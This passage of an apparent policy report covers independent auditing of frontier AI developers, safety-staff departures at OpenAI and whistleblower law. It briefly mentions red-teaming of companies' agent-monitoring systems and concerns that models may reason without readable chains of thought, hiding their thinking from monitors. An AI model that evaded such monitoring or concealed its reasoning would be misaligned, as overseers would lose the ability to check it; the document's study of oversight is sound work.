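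The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce. Factories in Gujarat became cleaner because a regulator read the reports and could punish the factories. More honest audits of AI developers would inform the public, but might not change what developers do unless someone can act on the findings.

### The evaluators of 2026

METR is the best known of the evaluators but is still a small organisation. It had 20 employees soon after it became independent in December 2023, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. By October 2026 it had fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC (2026) reports, though its income had grown much faster. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The money will fund risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems and investigations of incidents,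 among other work, according to METR's *Updates*.

Foundations and individual donors provide most of METR's funding, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part. METR can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies and says it has never taken funding from the companies, though it uses a significant amount of free tokens. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. These arrangements remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies to give it access.

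METR's recent work suggests that it is willing to publish awkward findings. In November, weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace, METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, saying that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions and that many of them matched his own. The finding may have been less awkward for Anthropic than it looks, because the company was about to sell shares and investors may like fast progress. Readers also can't easily judge how strict METR was, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

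Less prominent evaluators may have to accept worse terms. OpenAI and SecureBio agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it got four, even after reducing the scope of the work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

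Commercial firms are also entering model evaluation. Vals AI, a for-profit startup that builds tests of how well models do industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. The consultancy Accenture is a much larger entrant, and its AI business, Faculty, will work inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion over five years to building evaluation capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*.

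Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, saying the work is urgent, and Accenture also has a business promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position in 2000, when it earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it, and American law now limits the other services auditors may sell to companies they audit. Accenture's size offers some protection, since even Anthropic's whole $1 billion would come to $200 million a year, less than 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the managers at Faculty who run the project may care much more about keeping Anthropic as a client than Accenture's shareholders do.

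Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose such relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. METR's conflict-of-interest policy is looser, and balances "required skills and potential bias". A strict cooling-off rule would have applied to METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and started METR the same year. A narrower rule could bar people only from auditing a former employer, but auditors could still be tempted by the prospect of a future job with a developer. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* compares outside experts joining AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and industry. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science.

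### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer, partly because they wouldn't have enough time. He told Global Security Mag that in security audits of large companies, he has seen two auditors make real findings in the areas they reached, while the rest was "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

Small teams can find faults. METR's *Updates* describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done much the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks. A team of six could also check a narrow claim. If reading the records of one training task takes 20 minutes, reading a sample of 300 takes 100 hours, or about two working days for the team. If they found no faults,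 they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of tasks were faulty.

But Brundage and colleagues want audits to judge the whole company. Six people can't do that while a developer trains one model after another, so Krell is right about audits of that kind. METR can't simply send more people, because six at each of five developers would already take up 30 of its fewer than 50 staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team works in isolation even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but stops the six from asking those colleagues for help.

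More money would not quickly solve this. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Barnes said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised.

### Remedies

**Central funding.** Developers could pay into a common pool that an independent body spends on audits. In a September announcement covered by CNBC, Anthropic said it thinks funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". At $5 million a year each, audits of six developers would cost $30 million a year, less than half of what METR raised in six months. But central funding would do little without a legal right of access, because it replaces only the fee. METR already works without a fee, and developers still decide what it may see and whether it may return.

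**Assignment by a regulator.** If a regulator chose the auditor, developers could no longer shop for a lenient one, but the regulator might choose badly. In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute picked Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* notes that Scale mainly provided training data for AI, so it already had a commercial interest in the industry. A few months later Meta, itself a developer, bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. With so few evaluators available, a regulator may often have to choose between an expert with a conflict of interest and an independent evaluator with little experience.

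**Licensing.** Freedman argues that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large developers for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped draft a bill in Congress that would have the government license independent verification organisations, and California has passed similar laws. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation, with endorsements for specialities. This would help buyers and regulators recognise competence, but a licence makes auditors more honest only if someone checks their work and is willing to revoke the licence. Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and 29% of their readings under the usual system were falsely reported as within the limit.

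Changing auditors every few years would limit how close they get to a developer and let a new team find what the old one missed. In 2002, three former chairmen of America's Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it for audit firms. Rotation does not remove the incentive to please clients, as Gujarat's three-year limit shows, because a departing auditor still wants a reputation that will appeal to the next one. Rotation would also be expensive in AI because a new team may need months to learn a developer's systems, and there may be no equally good team to replace the old one.

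**Liability for negligent audits.** If people harmed by a model could sue an auditor who had carelessly approved it, auditors would have a stronger financial reason to be careful. This works poorly when the possible damage is far larger than the auditor's assets. A non-profit with $71 million can't compensate the victims of a disaster costing billions, and it might avoid auditing the most dangerous models or hedge every conclusion to reduce its risk of bankruptcy. Courts would also lack a settled standard for judging whether an audit was careful. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, designed to avoid leaving a gap in liability.

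**Internal audit.** *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a team inside the developer that reports directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. The team could check models, the security and monitoring systems around them, and the company's decision-making. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for developers that sign it to assign responsibility for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate.

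An internal team can see more and stay longer than most outsiders, which matters because major models appear roughly every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues. It can also find what outsiders miss, as in 2002, when internal auditors at the telecommunications company WorldCom uncovered a $3.8 billion accounting fraud that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had not caught. But the developer still pays the internal auditors, and a board may not stand up to a powerful founder. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, with a permanent chief auditor and outside specialists, but acknowledge that it may raise more doubts about independence than a fully outsourced one. The public may never see the findings either, so internal audit can supplement an outside audit but can't replace it.

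The best combination for AI is probably the one closest to the Gujarat experiment, with a common fund, an outside body that assigns auditors, and a second team that rechecks part of their work. Licensing could support it by making the loss of a licence a real penalty. The main obstacle is the shortage of auditors, so governments and donors would have to pay to train more of them before they could rely on these measures.

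A similar experiment could measure how lenient AI auditors are. There are too few developers to divide into two groups, but researchers could randomise individual claims about training. The developer would choose and pay the auditor for half of the claims, and an outside body would do both for the other half. Every auditor would have the same access and hours, and a second team would recheck the records without knowing who had hired the first. If false approvals fell as sharply as in Gujarat, from 29% to 6%, about 42 claims in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If larger trials found little or no difference, developers could go on hiring their own auditors, and reformers could concentrate on access and staffing.

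## What is lost when safety staff leave

Leaving training decisions to developers relies heavily on their own safety staff. If outsiders can't see a training run, these employees are the ones who might notice a problem and argue for stopping the run. Supporters of outside checks think this safeguard is weakening, and point to the many safety researchers who have left OpenAI since 2024. OpenAI responds that it has reorganised the safety work and still does it. Fast-growing companies always lose some staff, so a list of departures means little unless we know roughly how many to expect and what work those people did.

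### Departures from OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to study how people could control AI far more capable than themselves, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) lists three people who had already left: William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly dismissed for leaking information. According to The Decoder, Kokotajlo said he left because he no longer trusted the company's leaders to responsibly handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

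That August, Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him saying that people were "sort of individually giving up". He suspected that many of them shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it, but he couldn't speak for everyone. A spokesperson said OpenAI was proud of its record on safety and believed in its scientific approach to risk. By then the company had created a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board.

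OpenAI has since reorganized several more teams. The table also draws on Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

| Team | Date | What happened to its leader | Where the work or staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike resigned | Other research teams |
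| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigned | Other teams |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist", then left in July | All seven staff moved to other teams |
| Safety Systems | July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke left | Safety and research merged under one vice president, Mia Glaese |
| Preparedness | July 2026, disputed | Dylan Scandinaro moved to work on self-improving AI | Separate leads for biological risk, cybersecurity and other subjects |

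*OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the end of Mission Alignment a "routine reorganisation". Mark Chen, the company's research chief, defended the July merger, saying safety staff would influence decisions about models earlier and more directly. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the subject leads all report to its head of safety.

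OpenAI's closures of safety teams are hard to count. In August The Next Web called Preparedness the third safety structure OpenAI had dismantled, but left out Mission Alignment, which it had listed in July. Platformer describes Mission Alignment as a team that promoted the company's stated mission, so losing it may have mattered less for the safety of training than losing Superalignment. People who move to another team sometimes leave soon afterwards. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who had worked with Brundage, left weeks after AGI Readiness closed because she couldn't see a place at OpenAI for her kind of work.

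Many senior people outside safety left in the same period. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) mentions the departures of the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, as well as two more linked to safety, Sandhini Agarwal and the ethics head Chloé Bakalar. One of its sources called the executive exits an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. Achiam told staff that no single incident caused his departure, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

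### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew more attention than any of these, although he worked on pre-training, not on a safety team. On 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced that he was leaving the industry. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but did not dismiss it as fake. InfoCom reports that he had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, but concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

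Anthropic did not immediately comment. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Outsiders learned at least as much about this from Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, as from Coxon, who left.

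In October Coxon told the New York City Council that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet", according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. He wanted a slowdown in frontier development, and thought a "kill switch" for rogue systems might help only in the short term. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that he said humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. When the council's speaker asked OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer to put a number on the worst case, she said she did not know, and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable.

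Both news accounts describe Coxon's views on the industry's culture and future, but neither includes a specific fact about a training run. Such testimony may persuade a legislator that someone should inspect the records, but it gives an inspector little to check. Its political effect is also hard to isolate. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk endorsed a slowdown within days of the resignation, but more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter calling for one in July, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

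### How turnover can weaken oversight

Training records may show what a grader received, but often only the people involved can explain why. If one person knows the reason for a decision and has a 20% chance of leaving each year, there is a 36% chance that they will have left after two years. If three such people know it and leave independently, the chance that all three will have left is about 5%, but this protection is lost if the whole team leaves together.

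Hiring can also reduce the share of staff who remember a company's past. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022, and Anthropic's by 152%. At OpenAI's rate, about half of these employees would have joined within the past year even if nobody had left. An auditor could still ask longer-serving staff what happened, but newcomers may not know that a practice they take for granted was once controversial.

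When safety staff leave, fewer people remain to object before a decision is made. Suppose each member of a team has a 10% chance of noticing a problem and speaking up. The chance that nobody does is about 4% with 30 people and about 19% with 16. The real loss may be larger, because the people who leave may be the ones most likely to object. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that those who care most about quality are often the first to leave when it declines.

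Safety staff also need time and authority for their objections to have an effect. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 would give the head of safety a veto over a training run, but Saachi Jain, who took over from Heidecke in an interim role, reported to the executive in charge of both safety and research. Critics of the merger think this makes it harder for safety staff to delay a product. OpenAI's later decisions to slow work on one model in August and then to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra are some evidence against this view. The public doesn't know who argued for either decision.

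A senior safety researcher's resignation can warn outsiders of trouble inside a company, and it is one of the few such signs the public sees quickly. It is ambiguous, because people also leave for money, family or a more interesting job. The most useful warnings are specific enough to check. An auditor can't do much with the claim that products come before safety, but can investigate a claim that nobody checks what the graders receive. A researcher can give this warning only once, and learns little about later training runs after leaving.

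Safety staff who stay can become wary of speaking out. In 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that a "chilling effect" discouraged colleagues from publishing research on the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 made a similar complaint, and the company denied that it fires people for raising concerns. Even so, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers pressing for change from inside their companies.

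### What outsiders gain

Some of the expertise that developers lose goes to the organizations that check them. Beth Barnes founded METR after leaving OpenAI. In 2024 the American government appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language-model alignment team, as head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute. A rule that kept safety researchers at their companies for longer would probably worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators.

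Brundage's career since leaving OpenAI shows the benefit most clearly. When he resigned, he said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, though Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reports that he also said he had lacked time for important research and that it was hard to be impartial inside a company. He later became the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposed the four levels of audit. The proposal would probably have been less credible if he had still worked for a company it covers.

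Former employees can also criticise a company without risking their jobs, though some have signed agreements not to disparage it. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified at the hearing in New York. But their inside knowledge soon goes out of date. If a major model appears about every 110 days, about eight came out between Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI and his testimony.

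Experts also join AI companies from outside. Hashim lists several who did so in 2026, including the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who went to OpenAI. Ball's argument for joining was that decisions inside the companies, hidden from outsiders, will matter more to the future of AI than most people realise. If he is right, employees who leave become free to talk about the most important decisions but lose access to them.

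### Fourteen departures from a team of thirty

If 20% of employees leave each year, a team of 30 will lose six on average. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that OpenAI's AGI safety staff lost about 14, mostly within eight months. If each person has a 20% chance of leaving, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least 14 in a whole year is

P(*X* ≥ 14) = Σ C(30, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8³⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0009

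where the sum runs from *k* = 14 to 30. This is about one chance in 1,100, so ordinary turnover at that rate is a poor explanation.

The result depends heavily on the normal departure rate. At 30% a year, the chance of losing 14 or more people rises to 4%. Critics may also have noticed this team because it lost so many people. Among 20 similar teams, the chance that at least one would lose 14 or more is about 2% at the lower rate and 56% at the higher one.

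The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose platform tracks more than 650 million professionals. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they give the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later. If that share is *R*, the average yearly attrition is 1 − √*R*.

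| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly attrition | Expected yearly departures from a team of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 3.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.4 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 6.0 |

The assumed 20% is therefore close to OpenAI's measured rate. But the measurement covers recent hires of every kind, and safety researchers may leave at a different rate. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to assess because the companies are so small and young. The definition also varies between reports. Fortune (2025) describes the same 80% as the retention rate for people hired "over the last two years", which would include some who had only just arrived.

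Kokotajlo's count may also be wrong, since he gave round numbers and had left OpenAI four months earlier. Goldman names eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike. Adding those two and the three who left earlier gives 13, close to Kokotajlo's 14, though he may not have counted the same people. If four of his 14 had only changed teams, only ten would have left OpenAI, and a team with 20% attrition loses at least that many about 6% of the time.

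The departures were probably not independent either. When a respected leader resigns, some of the team may follow, and in November 2023 OpenAI's board had dismissed and quickly reinstated Altman, which could have unsettled many people at once. Shared causes like these make 14 departures less surprising, but they also support the critics' view that something at OpenAI drove the group away. The number of departures is fairly good evidence for that view but weak evidence about the reason, and it doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models less carefully afterwards.

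### Why the effect on training is hard to measure

No frontier developer publishes a regular count of its safety staff, so a fall from 30 to 16 could mean several things. Fourteen people might have resigned, or three might have resigned while 11 moved to product teams and continued the same work. Or 20 might have left and six joined, in which case most of the group's experience would be gone.

Even with good figures, a link between departures and unsafe training would not prove that one caused the other. A company's declining concern for safety may lead it both to lose safety staff and to take more risks. Interviews with former staff would not settle this either, because unhappy employees are more likely to leave, and those with a grievance may be more willing to explain why they left.

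A company with fewer safety staff may also find fewer faults, and so appear safer. The evidence from the grading errors is mixed. OpenAI had lost many AGI safety researchers, but it looked for its own error and found it. Anthropic, which had the best retention in SignalFire's data, took a long time to notice its larger error. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that keeping staff is not enough unless someone is assigned to look for a particular fault.

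### Staffing figures and exit interviews

A law could require developers to publish how many safety staff they had at the start and end of each year, and how many joined, left, or moved to or from other teams. These figures would distinguish resignations from reorganisations and cost very little to publish. Developers could inflate them by, for instance, counting content moderators as safety researchers, so an auditor would need to check job descriptions as well as the payroll. The figures should also include the computing power available to safety staff, because a large team may achieve little without enough for its experiments.

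American securities law requires a listed company to report when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, and to publish any letter the director has written about the circumstances. A similar rule could cover heads of safety. It would have revealed little about Achiam's departure, since he reported no single cause, but Leike might have put his complaints in a formal letter that OpenAI had to answer.

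Exit interviews with an auditor could reach people who would never post their reasons for leaving on social media. The auditor would ask everyone who leaves the same questions, such as whether they know of a false safety claim, who else knows about it and which records would confirm it. Because everyone would be interviewed, the auditor would not hear only from the angriest, and interviews with a random sample of current staff would show whether leavers see the company differently. The auditor should treat the answers as leads to check, since a former employee may be mistaken or resentful. Confidentiality would be difficult in a small team, where managers could easily guess who had said what.

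Researchers could test whether losing safety staff makes training less safe by studying absences unrelated to a company's behaviour. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang took a similar approach in 2010, when they studied the unexpected deaths of leading scientists and found that the output of those scientists' collaborators fell by 5% to 8%. An auditor could compare faults in training runs whose main safety reviewer was ill or on parental leave with faults in similar runs where the reviewer was present. This might underestimate the effect of a permanent departure, since colleagues can telephone someone on leave. If faults were clearly more common during absences, developers would have good reason to treat staff retention as a safety measure, and the public would have a stronger claim to see retention figures. If a reasonably large study found no difference, departures would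 matter mainly because of what former staff can tell outsiders.

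## Whistleblowing and talking to outside evaluators

Defenders of developer discretion can argue that an employee who sees a fault in training already has someone to tell, such as a manager, a hotline or the board. Supporters of mandatory audit want the employee to be free to tell an outside evaluator too. The disagreement became bitter in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been its main technical contact for METR. The importance of the disagreement depends on whether employees expose problems that formal checks miss, and whether they are willing to take the risk of doing so.

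### Why ordinary law fits AI badly

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. An accountant who reports false invoices can cite a fraud statute, but an engineer who finds that a grader has been reading a model's chain of thought usually has no statute to cite, however serious she thinks the fault is.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the protection American law gives whistleblowers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when they come from government employees. Protections for private workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal acts. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* adds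 that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud or breaches of securities rules. If Anthropic sells shares to the public, an employee who reports a false statement about training in its filings may be better protected than one who reports a dangerous training run.

Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in as a test case. They think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned a government body, since no one had yet broken into anything.

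Even under a better law, it would be hard to prove why a company fired someone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody outside the company can tell which account is true, and her former coworkers may decide for themselves why she was fired.

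### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at stake. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the agreements, and Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the equity clause and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares. Within days the company dropped the terms and began releasing former staff from them. The law had offered Kokotajlo little help, and he kept his equity because of the publicity.

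On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

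1. Make no agreement that bars criticism of the company over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding earned pay or equity.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Allow current and former staff to raise concerns with the same bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

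The second and third principles come close to describing METR, years before any developer let its staff work in the developer's offices. The fourth is the most demanding for companies, because it would let an employee publish confidential material after deciding that the official routes had failed.

In July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that its agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up government rewards for tips about securities fraud. The Commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to it, including through a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. The whistleblowers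 were worried about AI, but they had to base their complaint on securities law because that was where a rule against gagging agreements existed. A group of senators then wrote to OpenAI to ask what its non-retaliation policies are and who receives reports made through its internal channels.

Such clauses persisted after OpenAI backed down. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that in October 2026 staff at Google DeepMind in Britain found a lifelong ban on criticising Google in their contracts. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had resigned, posted the version he signed in 2024 and noted that it made no exception for legally protected disclosures. Google told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and removed the lifelong part for new hires, but left existing contracts unchanged. British law already voids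 any term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. One employee thought the ban was probably unenforceable but feared it would silence people anyway. That seems right, since few engineers will hire a lawyer to find out which parts of their contract are void.

### What the laws protect

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law with whistleblower rules written for frontier developers. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in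 a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this high threshold but don't mention that covered employees may also report breaches of the Act's rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and truthful statements.

SB 53 has some strong provisions for whistleblowers. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that protected activity contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues.

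The weak point is the definition of a covered employee. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed it. An engineer who builds reinforcement learning tasks is well placed to notice that graders can read the reasoning in some of them, but she probably isn't covered because her job is to build tasks. She would also struggle to connect the fault to a specific danger of 50 deaths.

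Her position is much stronger if the company has publicly said that its graders never saw the chain of thought. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If she reasonably believes the company has made one, she can report a breach of law, and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who does so through the proper channels. The company could argue that it made the statement in good faith, but she would not have to disprove that before speaking. Employees therefore have firmer legal ground for contradicting a developer that publishes exact claims about its training, and very little if it publishes nothing.

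European law protects more people. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and job applicants who learn of a breach through their work. From August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. In November 2025 the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches anonymously in any official EU language. Reports must concern a breach, as under most American laws, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious fault in training could itself be a breach.

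The main federal proposal in the United States is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress (2025), a worker would be protected if she reasonably believed that the conduct she reported was an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". She would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law, as Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), a violation would include a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. The engineer in the example could rely on this provision if she had told her managers and they had done nothing, but she might still have to argue that a grading error is such a danger.

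| Law or bill | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | In force |
| Section 1102.5 (California) | Any employee | Breaches of law | Public bodies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | In force |
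| Whistleblower Directive and AI Act (EU) | Workers, former workers, contractors, shareholders, applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or public authorities; the public as a last resort | In force |
| Employment Rights Act 1996 (UK) | Workers | Crimes, legal breaches, dangers to health and safety | Employer or regulator; others on stricter conditions | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees, contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a danger | Regulators, Justice Department, Congress, supervisors | Pending |

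Grassley's bill has been waiting since May 2025, and PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still with the Senate's health and labour committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his original bill by unanimous consent, and on 5 November Legal 500 described it as pending. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who report concerns about AI, wants the bill to go further. It asks for a ban on gagging agreements, modelled on Rule 21F-17, and for protection for people who go public because other reporting has failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

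Tam's *United States*, an overview of American frontier AI rules, says that Connecticut has chosen a narrow law centred on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal law would protect whistleblowers and require outside evaluators to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours about certain imminent risks.

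Companies also have their own policies. In 2024, OpenAI published one on raising concerns, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and Anthropic promised that none of its non-disparagement clauses would stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. Such a promise can be broader than most statutes because it can cover faults that break no law. But the company interprets its own promise, and employees usually learn its interpretation only after they have spoken.

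### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a well-known 2025 paper on why developers should preserve readable chains of thought. At OpenAI they continued to argue for this, and they and their colleague Jasmine Wang were unusually frank in public. thezvi quotes Balesni saying the chance that AI kills everyone is above 10%, and Korbak saying he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he was allowed to say so.

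*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction published in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs in which models reason without writing their steps down. Balesni wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI, discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it. During the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak also spoke to Greenblatt, on OpenAI's Slack and on the private messaging app Signal.

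On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

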